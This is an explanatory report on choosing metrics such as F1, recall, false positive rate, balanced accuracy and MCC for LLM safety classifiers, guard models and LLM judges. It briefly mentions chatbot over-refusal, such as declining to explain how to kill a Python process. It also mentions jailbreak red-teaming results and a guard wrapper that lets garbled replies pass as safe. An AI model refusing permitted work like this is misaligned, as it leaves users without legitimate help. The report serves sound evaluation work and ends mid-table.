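# Choosing F1, recall, specificity and false positive rate for safety classifiers and LLM judges

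## What does a safety classifier decide, and how are its errors counted?

A safety classifier is an automated system that labels text from a large language model (LLM) as safe or unsafe. Companies use safety classifiers to keep chatbots' harmful answers from reaching users, and researchers use them to count how often a model gives harmful answers in tests. A classifier can wrongly label an unsafe output safe (a missed harm) or a safe output unsafe (a false alarm). Recall, specificity, the false positive rate, precision, accuracy and F1 summarise these errors differently, so the same classifier can score well on one and poorly on another.

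### Guard models and LLM judges

Some safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. An early example is Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Each call to the guard contains a numbered list of harm categories, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. The reply begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line names the violated categories. Since the verdict is the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, a program can also use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. The operator then sets a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels the text unsafe.

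Other guards return a score or more than two labels, which someone has to convert into two classes before counting errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a guard called JailJudge that gives each output a number, and anything above 2 counts as a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). The guard in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. A strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode treats it as safe. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts from a chatbot demo, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On Aegis, another prompt set, strict mode has the higher F1, at 91.4% compared with 76.0% in loose mode.

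An LLM judge is a language model that gets its task from a prompt and gives a verdict on another model's output, usually as text that a program must parse. The judge prompt in *ForeSight* (2026) includes only the assistant's output and requires a one-line reply, either {"label": 0} for safe or {"label": 1} for harmful. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote a similar short prompt for two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, and compared them with specialist guards. A judge often returns a label without a score. GPT-4 gave no scores in Inan and colleagues' tests, so they could compare it with Llama Guard only on metrics computed from a single fixed set of labels.

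### Classifying a prompt and classifying a response

A classifier can label what the user asked or what the model answered, and the two labels often differ. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and gets an unsafe answer that suggests stealing one from a zoo. The opposite case, in which a harmful request gets a harmless refusal, is routine in safety testing.

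In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, and had four models answer them. Only 45% of the final responses in the resulting test set were unsafe, even though two of the models were variants with their refusal behaviour suppressed. Using each prompt's label for its response would therefore mean scoring a classifier against some incorrect labels.

A guard model's good result on classifying prompts is weak evidence that it classifies responses well, and vice versa. WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, has an F1 of 88.9% on prompts and 75.4% on responses in the test set that Rao, Han and colleagues built for it in *WildGuard* (2024). The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) classifies only prompts, before they reach the main model, while *GLiGuard* (2026) covers both tasks and tests them on separate groups of benchmarks. The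 Artificial Analysis comparison covered 7,232 prompts and left every guard's response slot empty, so its recall and specificity figures measure only how well the guards screen prompts.

When a classifier judges a response, it matters whether it also sees the prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic replaced a pair of classifiers, one that saw only inputs and one that saw only outputs, with a single classifier that assesses the output in the context of its input. Paid attackers then found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The new rate is about half the old one, but it is uncertain because it is based on only 2 vulnerabilities.

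Rao and colleagues also label whether the response refuses. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a chatbot may explain the command or may wrongly decline to discuss violence. Both replies are safe, so a response classifier that labels them safe has made no error, but its labels don't record whether the chatbot was too cautious. Over-refusal by a chatbot and false alarms by a classifier are easy to confuse because both leave a user without a legitimate answer.

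### Where the labels go

In a live product, the label can decide whether the user sees the answer. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic in a trial deployment, against 0.38% for its predecessor. If a classifier misses harmful content, the user receives it. False alarms also affect users, because according to Anthropic, a blocked request to its Fable models either moves to another model or pauses the conversation, depending on the user's settings.

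Sending an output for further review is a milder step than blocking it. An earlier version of the same Anthropic system screened everything with a classifier that used little compute, then passed roughly 10% of traffic to a more accurate one that used more. A false alarm at the first stage triggers a second check but doesn't by itself block an answer, so the operator can let the first stage flag far more than a blocking classifier could. A missed harm is more serious than a false alarm, because an output that the first stage labels safe never gets the second check. The second reviewer can also be a person, in which case a false alarm takes up that person's time.

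In benchmark scoring, labels are counted to support a claim about a model or a defence, with no user involved. When Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard as a filter on a chatbot, they had GPT-4 label each reply to 2,000 harmful prompts as compliance or refusal. The share of successful attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4% with the filter. Both percentages depend on GPT-4's labels, so counting some compliant replies as refusals would make the defence look better than it is, and the opposite error would make it look worse.

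### The four counts and the metrics built from them

To count errors, a tester needs a reference label for each output, meaning the label treated as correct. This label usually comes from human annotators, who often disagree. Three people labelled each item of WildGuard's test set, and Rao and colleagues took the majority view. Agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu and colleagues instead used the majority vote of three large models, with humans stepping in where the models could not point to supporting text. Some of the errors a test attributes to a classifier will therefore be errors in the reference labels.

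With "unsafe" as the positive class, each response falls into one of four categories. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 80 of the unsafe responses (true positives) and misses 20 (false negatives). It also flags 45 of the 900 safe responses (false positives) and passes the other 855 (true negatives).

| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe |
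|---|---|---|
| Classifier says unsafe | True positives (TP): 80 | False positives (FP), or false alarms: 45 |
| Classifier says safe | False negatives (FN), or missed harms: 20 | True negatives (TN): 855 |

*Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) lists more than two dozen metrics built from these four numbers. Six of them matter most for safety classifiers.

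| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | Share of unsafe outputs labelled unsafe | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of safe outputs labelled safe | TN / (TN + FP) | 855 / 900 = 95% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of safe outputs labelled unsafe | FP / (FP + TN) | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of outputs labelled unsafe that really are unsafe | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
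| Accuracy | Share of all outputs labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 225 = 0.71 |

Specificity is one minus FPR, so reporting both adds no information. The same is true of recall and the false negative rate, the share of unsafe outputs that the classifier misses (20% here).

The four counts in the table have only two free quantities between them, as Hand and colleagues point out. The test set fixes how many outputs are unsafe and how many are safe, so classifiers can differ only in how they split each group. With 100 unsafe and 900 safe responses, recall and FPR determine the other counts and precision. Recall of 80% gives 80 true positives, and an FPR of 5% gives 45 false positives, so precision is 80 out of 125. F1 combines the two quantities into one number. Much of the criticism of F1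 is that it doesn't use true negatives, which here leaves out the 855 safe responses that the classifier correctly allowed.

Hand and colleagues note that some authors use "false positive rate" for one minus precision, the share of flagged outputs that are safe. In the example, that share is 45 out of 125, or 36%, while the FPR as defined above is 5%. Both figures count the same 45 false alarms but divide by different totals, so a reader who meets an unexplained "false positive rate" needs to check the denominator.

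In this example, the classifier flags 125 responses when only 100 are unsafe, so a benchmark that relied on it would report a harm rate of 12.5% instead of the true 10%. None of the six metrics shows this error directly. If the classifier had raised 20 false alarms instead of 45, they would have offset the 20 harmful responses it labelled safe, and the reported rate would have been correct despite both kinds of error.

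### Why accuracy is rarely enough

Accuracy is the most intuitive of the six and was the standard choice for a long time. Hand and colleagues cite a survey of studies of classification methods in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates, and an error rate is one minus accuracy.

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. A classifier that labels all 1,000 responses safe labels 900 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, only 3.5 points below that of the classifier in the example, but its recall is zero. Real test sets can be more imbalanced. About 7% of the prompts in the ToxicChat test set are toxic, according to Artificial Analysis, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be about 93% accurate (own calculation).

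Accuracy behaves this way because it is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the size of each class. In the example, recall has a weight of 0.1 and specificity a weight of 0.9, so raising recall by ten percentage points raises accuracy by only one. Accuracy also gives false alarms and missed unsafe responses equal weight. A second classifier that raised no false alarms but missed 65 of the 100 unsafe responses would also make 65 errors and have an accuracy of 93.5%, but its recall would be 35%. Despite their equal accuracy, the two classifiers would perform very differently in a product that has to block dangerous answers.

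### Which class is positive

If "safe" becomes the positive class, every metric in the table except accuracy changes, even though the classifier and its 65 errors stay the same. In the example, recall would become 95% and specificity 80%, precision would rise from 64% to about 98%, and F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.96.

Work on safety classifiers commonly treats "unsafe" as the positive class. Inan and colleagues say so explicitly, and Cunningham and colleagues label harmful exchanges 1. This convention is not universal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls safe training prompts "positive" and unsafe ones "negative". In *Safe responses matter* (2026), a score above the threshold means that the output is safe, so raising the threshold makes the guard stricter, whereas it would make Llama Guard more lenient. If a report gives recall or F1 without naming the positive class, readers have to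 guess which error the number measures.

### A reply with no verdict

The four cells assume that the classifier always answers. An LLM judge has a fifth possible outcome, which is output that contains no readable safe or unsafe verdict. The judge may refuse the task or write an essay that never reaches a label. In 2023, Inan and colleagues found that the plain Llama 2 model, prompted to do Llama Guard's job without special training, produced only malformed replies. Such replies can also go unnoticed. The Llama Guard 3 wrapper described in Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* documentation treats content as valid unless the guard's reply contains the word "unsafe", so a garbled reply without that word passes as safe.

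## What does F1 measure, and what does it leave out?

F1 is high only when a classifier catches most unsafe outputs and most of what it flags is unsafe. It doesn't count true negatives, the safe outputs that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. That made sense in document search, where F1 originated, but less so for a chatbot filter, which mostly has to let safe answers through.

### From document search to classification

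In the 1970s, researchers on document retrieval wanted one number for how well a system answers a query. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, compared the set of relevant documents, A, with the set of documents that the system retrieves, B. The measure, E, is the number of documents in only one of the two sets divided by |A| + |B|, the sum of the two set sizes. E is 0 for a perfect search, when the sets are identical, and 1 for a search that finds nothing relevant. F1 is 1 − E.

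Documents that the system rightly leaves alone are neither relevant nor retrieved, so they are not counted in the calculation. This hardly matters for a library, because a search gets no better when the library buys a thousand more books on other subjects. Van Rijsbergen also considered the false positive rate, which retrieval researchers call fallout. In a large collection almost every document is irrelevant, so fallout is close to the number of irrelevant documents retrieved divided by the size of the collection, and precision works just as well. But he warns that directly comparing collections with different shares of relevant documents requires either correcting for that share or using fallout.

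The general form of E has a parameter, β, that sets the weight of recall relative to precision. The corresponding score is Fβ, and F1 is the case β = 1. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) reports that the measure moved into information extraction at a 1992 evaluation conference, MUC-4, and was named F by accident, after a different function in van Rijsbergen's book. It then spread to text classification, where accuracy was of little use for rare classes. Many of the publications covered in the review give no reason for using F1, or only that others in the field use it.

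### Why true negatives drop out

The formula in terms of counts follows from the definition in three steps:

- F1 = 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall)
- 1/precision = (TP + FP) / TP, and 1/recall = (TP + FN) / TP
- Adding the two gives (2TP + FP + FN) / TP, so F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives (TN), the safe responses that the classifier correctly passes. If a tester adds 9,000 easy safe responses to the earlier example of 1,000 responses and the classifier passes all of them, the false positive rate falls from 5% to about 0.45%, while F1 stays at 0.71.

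On a fixed test set, true negatives affect F1 indirectly. Correcting a false alarm turns a false positive into a true negative, and having fewer false positives raises F1. But F1 doesn't account for how many safe responses the false alarms came from, so 45 false alarms among 900 safe responses have the same effect on F1 as 45 among 9,900.

Precision and recall are both probabilities, but F1, their harmonic mean, has no such direct interpretation. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) proposes F-star, which is F1 / (2 − F1), or TP / (TP + FP + FN). Among outputs that are unsafe, flagged or both, F-star is the share that are both. In the example it is 80 out of 145, or 55%. F-star is easier to interpret than F1, but it always ranks classifiers in the same order and also ignores true negatives.

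### Three classifiers with the same F1

Very different classifiers can have the same F1. Christen and colleagues give an example of three classifiers that all have an F1 of 0.769 on 1,000 items, 300 of them positive. In the table, "positive" means unsafe. This report adds the classifier names and calculates the counts from the published rates and class sizes.

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
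| True positives | 195 | 250 | 280 |
| False alarms | 12 | 100 | 148 |
| Missed harms | 105 | 50 | 20 |
| True negatives | 688 | 600 | 552 |
| Precision | 0.942 | 0.714 | 0.654 |
| Recall | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.933 |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

F1 doesn't help in choosing between the two classifiers, even though they make different errors. The lenient one lets through more than a third of the unsafe outputs. The strict one lets through one in fifteen, but it also flags a fifth of the safe outputs. The lenient classifier would be a poor choice for blocking weapons instructions, and the strict one would soon annoy users of a homework helper.

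These are three points on the line FP = 1.6 × TP − 300. Every classifier on that line has an F1 of 0.769 on this test set, so F1 stays the same if each additional unsafe output caught comes with 1.6 additional false alarms. Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall. They also call it dangerous to tune a system automatically on F1 alone, because the tuning can end anywhere on such a line.

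### An average with moving weights

F1 can also be written as an ordinary weighted average of recall and precision:

F1 = p × recall + (1 − p) × precision, where p = (TP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The weight of recall, p, is the number of unsafe outputs in the test set divided by the sum of that number and the number of outputs flagged, TP + FP. It therefore falls as the classifier flags more. The test set has 300 unsafe outputs, so p is 300/507, or 0.592, for the lenient classifier, which flags 207 outputs. It is 0.462 for the middle classifier and 0.412 for the strict one, which flags 428. Recall gets more than half the weight only when a classifier flags fewer outputs than are really unsafe.

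Christen and colleagues find this unacceptable because how much recall matters should depend on the problem, not on whether the classifier is a neural network or some other kind of model. They propose setting each classifier's threshold so that all of them flag the same number of outputs, which makes p equal for all. That isn't possible for an LLM judge that returns only a label.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because p also equals precision / (precision + recall). The larger weight therefore always goes to whichever of the two is lower, which pulls the score towards it. Van Rijsbergen wanted that behaviour. His derivation assumes that a searcher will give up some precision for more recall, but less and less willingly as recall rises. Anyone who accepts this assumption should expect the weights to change. The assumption doesn't single out the harmonic mean, though, because the geometric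 mean of precision and recall also satisfies it, as Christen and colleagues point out.

### What a classifier that flags everything scores

A classifier that labels every output unsafe has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate b, the share of outputs that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2b / (1 + b).

| Base rate | F1 when everything is flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
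| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

No strategy that ignores the content gets a higher F1 than flagging every output. If a program flags outputs at random with probability q, its precision is about b, the share of outputs that are actually positive, and its recall is about q. Its F1 is therefore roughly 2bq / (b + q), which increases with q up to q = 1 (own calculation).

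An F1 score therefore means little without the base rate. Sebastiani (2015), in *An Axiomatically Derived Measure for the Evaluation of Classification Algorithms*, asks whether an F1 of 0.70 is a good result. It is if 1% of the items are positive, but if 60% are positive, it is worse than flagging everything. Safety test sets often have base rates high enough for this to matter. In Wu and colleagues' test set, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.73 on the prompts and 0.62 on the responses (own calculation).

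*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes how language researchers exploited the same weakness in systems that decide whether a word is a noun or a verb. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, and the researchers found that they could raise the F-score by always labelling it a noun instead of using a proper statistical model. With "noun" as the positive class, this gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 90%, although the system no longer distinguishes the noun from the verb.

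### Swapping the classes and averaging over them

When "safe" is the positive class, F1 becomes 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), and the three classifiers above no longer tie. The lenient one scores 0.92, the middle one 0.89 and the strict one 0.87 (own calculation). Because most outputs are safe, this F1 depends mainly on the total number of errors, and the lenient classifier makes the fewest.

Some reports avoid choosing a positive class by averaging, and the names for these averages are a mess. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sorts out the main ones:

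- **Macro F1** usually means the plain average of the two F1 scores, one with each class as positive. It is the same whichever class is called positive, but it still changes with the base rate.
- A second measure, also called macro F1, averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. It can differ from the first by as much as 0.5.
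- **Micro F1** pools the counts of both classes before applying the formula. Every error is then a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, and the result is simply accuracy.
- **Weighted F1** averages the class scores in proportion to class size. It behaves much like accuracy, except that correcting an error can sometimes lower it.

Even specialists confuse the different versions of F1. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating judges, gives "micro average F1" as another name for the ordinary F1 of the positive class. That is wrong under Opitz's definition, which pools both classes. In the example of 1,000 responses, the ordinary F1 is 0.71 and the pooled F1 is 0.935. Opitz also looked at 42 overview papers for language processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. One team trained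 its system for one of the two versions of macro F1 and learned later that the organisers used the other.

The same choice arises when a tester combines results from several benchmarks or harm categories. Pooling the counts lets the largest benchmark dominate the result, while averaging the separate scores gives every benchmark equal weight. Powers objects to averaging F1. He argues that an average of recalls is still a share of unsafe outputs, but that each F1 has a denominator that depends partly on how many outputs the classifier flagged, so an average of F1 scores isn't a share of any set of outputs.

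### Test sets with only one class

Many safety tests contain examples of only one class. A set of successful jailbreaks has only unsafe responses, and a set built to catch over-blocking has only safe ones.

When every output is unsafe, false alarms are impossible, so any classifier that flags something has a precision of 1. F1 is then 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which depends only on recall but is higher than recall whenever recall is below 1. A classifier that misses half of the unsafe outputs has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

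F1 is uninformative when every output in a test set is safe. There are no true positives to find, so F1 is 0 whether the classifier flags one output or all of them. If it flags none, the formula gives 0/0. According to Sebastiani, some researchers count this case as 1 because every label is correct, others count it as 0, and most don't say which they use. The choice can affect published averages. In Reuters-21578, a standard collection of news articles, 25 of the 115 categories that researchers normally use have no positive items, so more than a fifth of a macro average over categories depends on this choice. A guard model tested separately on each harm category can run into the same problem. When a test set has only one class, recall is informative if the outputs are all unsafe, and the false positive rate is informative if they are all safe.

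### The case for F1

When unsafe outputs are rare, F1 is low for classifiers that flag everything or nothing. A classifier that flags nothing has an F1 of 0, however high its accuracy. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and the arithmetic mean of its precision and recall is above 0.5, but its F1 is 0.02. At that base rate, a classifier needs reasonably good precision and recall to get a high F1.

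Leaving out true negatives is also right for some jobs. Hand and colleagues list "complete" use of all four counts and deliberately ignoring some of them as separate properties, either of which may suit a given aim. Suppose a team searches millions of logged conversations for unsafe outputs and sends whatever the classifier flags to human reviewers. The team cares how much of the harm it finds, which recall measures, and how much of the reviewers' time it wastes, which precision measures. The number of harmless chats in the log is of little use to the team. Powers, though hostile to F1, accepts that it is "not unreasonable" when only one class is of interest.

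*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a more formal defence of F1. It proves that every Fβ satisfies a set of axioms for sensibly ranking classifiers, while the arithmetic and geometric means of precision and recall do not. It also shows that as β grows, the Fβ ranking moves by the shortest route from the precision ranking to the recall ranking.

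The case for using an Fβ score is stronger than the case for F1, which sets β to 1. As β rises from zero, the Fβ ranking moves from precision's ranking towards recall's. At the halfway point it disagrees equally with both, and F1 is often far from that point. For 16 entries in a medical imaging competition, β = 0.426 gave the halfway ranking. No single β works everywhere, because every Fβ ranks like precision when positives are very rare and like recall when they are very common. The halfway point is only a convention, and a team with a reason to favour recall doesn't need to aim for it.

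### The axiomatic case against it

Sebastiani also argued from axioms and came to the opposite verdict. He proposed eight properties that a measure of classification should have and proved that F1 lacks five of them:

- Correcting an error should always improve the score. When a classifier has no true positives, F1 is 0 however many false alarms it raises.
- Small changes in the counts should produce small changes in the score. On an all-safe test set, F1 can jump from 1 to 0 with one false alarm.
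- Random guessing should have the same expected score on every test set.
- Flagging everything should have the same score on every test set that contains both classes, and so should flagging nothing.
- Swapping the positive and negative class should leave the score unchanged.

These failures differ in importance for safety work. The first two arise only in extreme cases, though one-class test sets make such cases common. Sebastiani calls the axiom behind the last one desirable but probably not fundamental, and in safety classification the classes aren't interchangeable anyway. The failures on guessing and on flagging everything matter most, because they prevent F1 scores from being compared across test sets. F1 can satisfy the axioms of Piérard and colleagues and still violate Sebastiani's, because theirs concern whether an ordering of classifiers is coherent, while several of his concern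 whether the number can be read on its own.

Powers goes further and says that some other measure is always better than F1. The one exception he allows in practice is when a classifier flags exactly as many outputs as are unsafe. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and the choice between F1 and its main alternatives no longer matters.

### What balanced accuracy and MCC repair

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so swapping the positive and negative classes doesn't change it. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and guessing at random all give 0.5 at any base rate. Youden's J and Sebastiani's later proposal, K, are the same measure on a different scale, recall + specificity − 1. K also covers test sets that contain only one class, where it uses whichever of the two rates is defined.

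The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the reference labels, with both coded as 0 and 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four confusion-matrix counts. It is 1 for perfect labels, about 0 for random guesses, and the same whichever class is treated as positive. But Opitz shows that MCC still varies with the base rate and that an additional error can occasionally raise it. MCC is also undefined when the test set has only one class.

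Both measures break the tie between the three classifiers, in opposite directions (own calculation).

| | Lenient | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unsafe positive | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Macro F1 (average of the two) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| MCC | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue for balanced accuracy for judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. If a model's true rate of violations is x, the judge reports a rate of recall × x + FPR × (1 − x). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by recall − FPR, which is Youden's J, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. They compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of them violations. The counts and reported rates below follow from their results (own calculation).

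| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught / missed | 63 / 20 | 47 / 36 |
| Safe outputs flagged / passed | 133 / 784 | 69 / 848 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Violation rate the judge reports | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge B has the higher F1, but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. If two models' true violation rates differed by 10 percentage points, the measured gap would be about 6 points with A and 5 with B. However, B's estimate of the violation rate itself is much closer to the truth. A also flags more outputs, which adds random variation to its results. For small differences near this base rate, A's measured gap is about 25% larger than B's and its sampling noise about 24% larger, so the two judges are almost equally good at telling models apart (own calculation).

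Their simulation is better evidence for the general claim. Out of three judges, balanced accuracy identified the one that best ranked five models in 75.2% of 100,000 random scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges' recall and false positive rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many judges were no better than guessing. Real candidates usually have more similar rates, so the advantage of balanced accuracy could be smaller.

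Balanced accuracy shares F1's central problem, which is that a single score can hide which errors a judge makes. A judge with 95% recall and 75% specificity scores 0.85, the same as one with 75% recall and 95% specificity, although the first misses 5% of harmful cases and the second misses 25%. Collot and colleagues prefer a single number because two judges may each be better on one of the two rates, which doesn't show which judge to choose. Balanced accuracy ranks them by weighting the two rates equally, regardless of how serious a missed harm or a false alarm is in the use at hand.

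## How much worse than a false alarm does F1 treat a missed harm?

At an F1 of 0.9, one missed harm counts as much as about 1.2 false alarms, and at an F1 of 0.5 it counts as much as three. This ratio depends only on the F1 score, whatever the stakes, and rises as the score falls. It comes from setting the threshold that minimises the cost of errors equal to the threshold that maximises F1.

### The threshold that minimises cost

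Suppose a classifier gives an output a probability p of being unsafe. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a missed harm, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the output is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × c_FP. Passing it is a mistake only if it is unsafe, so the expected cost of passing is p × c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when

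(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN, or equivalently p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

This is the two-class case of a rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives for any weighting of outcomes. The threshold depends only on how many times as bad a missed harm is as a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed harm is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and the operator should block many outputs that are probably safe. Elkan gives the example of a bank that is right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

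The rule needs calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, one in ten of the outputs given a probability of 0.1 is unsafe. A guard model's scores may not be calibrated. In that case, *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) suggests trying many thresholds on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total penalty for errors. This works as long as the classifier generally scores unsafe outputs higher than safe ones.

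Both costs also need the same baseline. Elkan criticises a published loan dataset in which turning down a customer who would have defaulted costs 0 and turning down one who would have repaid costs 1, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. A similar mistake is easy to make with a review queue, where every flagged output takes up a reviewer's time, whether or not it is unsafe. If a review costs 1 and an unsafe output that reaches a user costs 20, missing that output costs 19 more than catching it. So c_FN is 19, c_FP is 1, and the threshold is 1/20.

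### The threshold that maximises F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.8, the classifier should flag everything with a probability of being harmful of at least 0.4.

On a large test set, this follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator is the number of flagged outputs plus the number of unsafe ones. If the classifier flags one more output, which has probability p of being unsafe, the numerator grows by 2p on average and the denominator grows by 1. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction, so F1 rises only if 2p is greater than the current F1. A classifier that flags outputs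 from most to least suspicious therefore raises F1 until p falls to half the F1 it has reached, and flagging more outputs after that would lower it.

F1 can't exceed 1, so this threshold can't exceed 0.5. Unlike the cost-based threshold, it also depends on the other outputs in the test set. In Lipton and colleagues' example, an output with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if it is the most suspicious one in its batch. If all the others have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same output should pass.

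The dependence on achievable F1 can lead to strange decisions when a classifier is weak. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 possible labels. When the classifier lacked useful information about a rare label, maximising macro F1 meant applying that label often. A guard model with a separate threshold for each harm category could have the same problem, and would then raise the most false alarms in the categories it detects least well.

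### The implied cost ratio

If an operator chooses the threshold that maximises F1, the choice minimises cost only for one particular ratio of costs. Setting F/2 equal to c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where F is the best achievable F1, gives

c_FN / c_FP = (2 − F) / F

| Best F1 | Threshold | False alarms equal to one missed harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
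| 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 5.7 |

The ratio also equals 1 + (FP + FN) / TP, which is 1 plus the number of errors per unsafe response caught. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, 65 errors and 80 unsafe responses caught, it is 1.8.

The ratio doesn't depend on what the unsafe outputs contain. A filter for weapons instructions and a filter for swear words both have a ratio of 1.5 if their best F1 is 0.8. If a team raises the weapons filter's best F1 from 0.5 to 0.9 and sets the threshold to maximize F1 both times, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A missed set of weapons instructions then counts as 1.2 false alarms instead of 3, although the instructions are as dangerous as before.

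The ratio doesn't depend on calibration or even on having a threshold. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, show that on a given test set, all classifiers with the same F1 lie on a straight line when one plots missed harms against false alarms. If U is the number of unsafe outputs, the line is

F × FP + (2 − F) × FN = 2U × (1 − F)

At an F1 score of F, a false alarm has a weight of F and a missed harm a weight of 2 − F, so a missed harm counts (2 − F) / F times as much. The three classifiers in the previous section all have an F1 of 0.769, and they trade (2 − 0.769) / 0.769 = 1.6 false alarms for each extra unsafe output caught. At WildGuard's F1 scores, a missed harm counts 1.25 times as much as a false alarm on prompts and 1.65 times as much on responses (own calculation).

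By the same algebra, one classifier has a higher F1 than another exactly when its errors add up to less, counting each false alarm as one and each miss as the ratio implied by the other's F1. Of the two judges that Collot and colleagues compared, judge A misses 16 fewer violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Judge B's F1 of 0.47 implies a ratio of only 3.2, so B has the higher F1 (own calculation).

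Balanced accuracy has an implied ratio too. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, points out that it weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of the class in which the error occurs. In Collot and colleagues' test set, a missed violation therefore counts as much as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms, so balanced accuracy favours A. Their disagreement with F1 is thus partly about how much each error should count, which both metrics leave implicit.

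### F-beta

The usual remedy for people who want recall to count for more is Fβ with a β above 1, which gives recall β² times the weight of precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

The proof for F1 also works for Fβ, with one change. Flagging another output now adds (1 + β²) × p to the numerator on average and still adds 1 to the denominator, so the best threshold is F / (1 + β²), where F is the best achievable Fβ. The implied cost ratio is (1 + β² − F) / F. If the best achievable F2 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.16 and a missed harm counts as much as 5.25 false alarms. If the best achievable F3 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.08 and a missed harm counts as much as 11.5 false alarms.

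| Score | Ratio implied by F1 | Ratio implied by F2 | Ratio implied by F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
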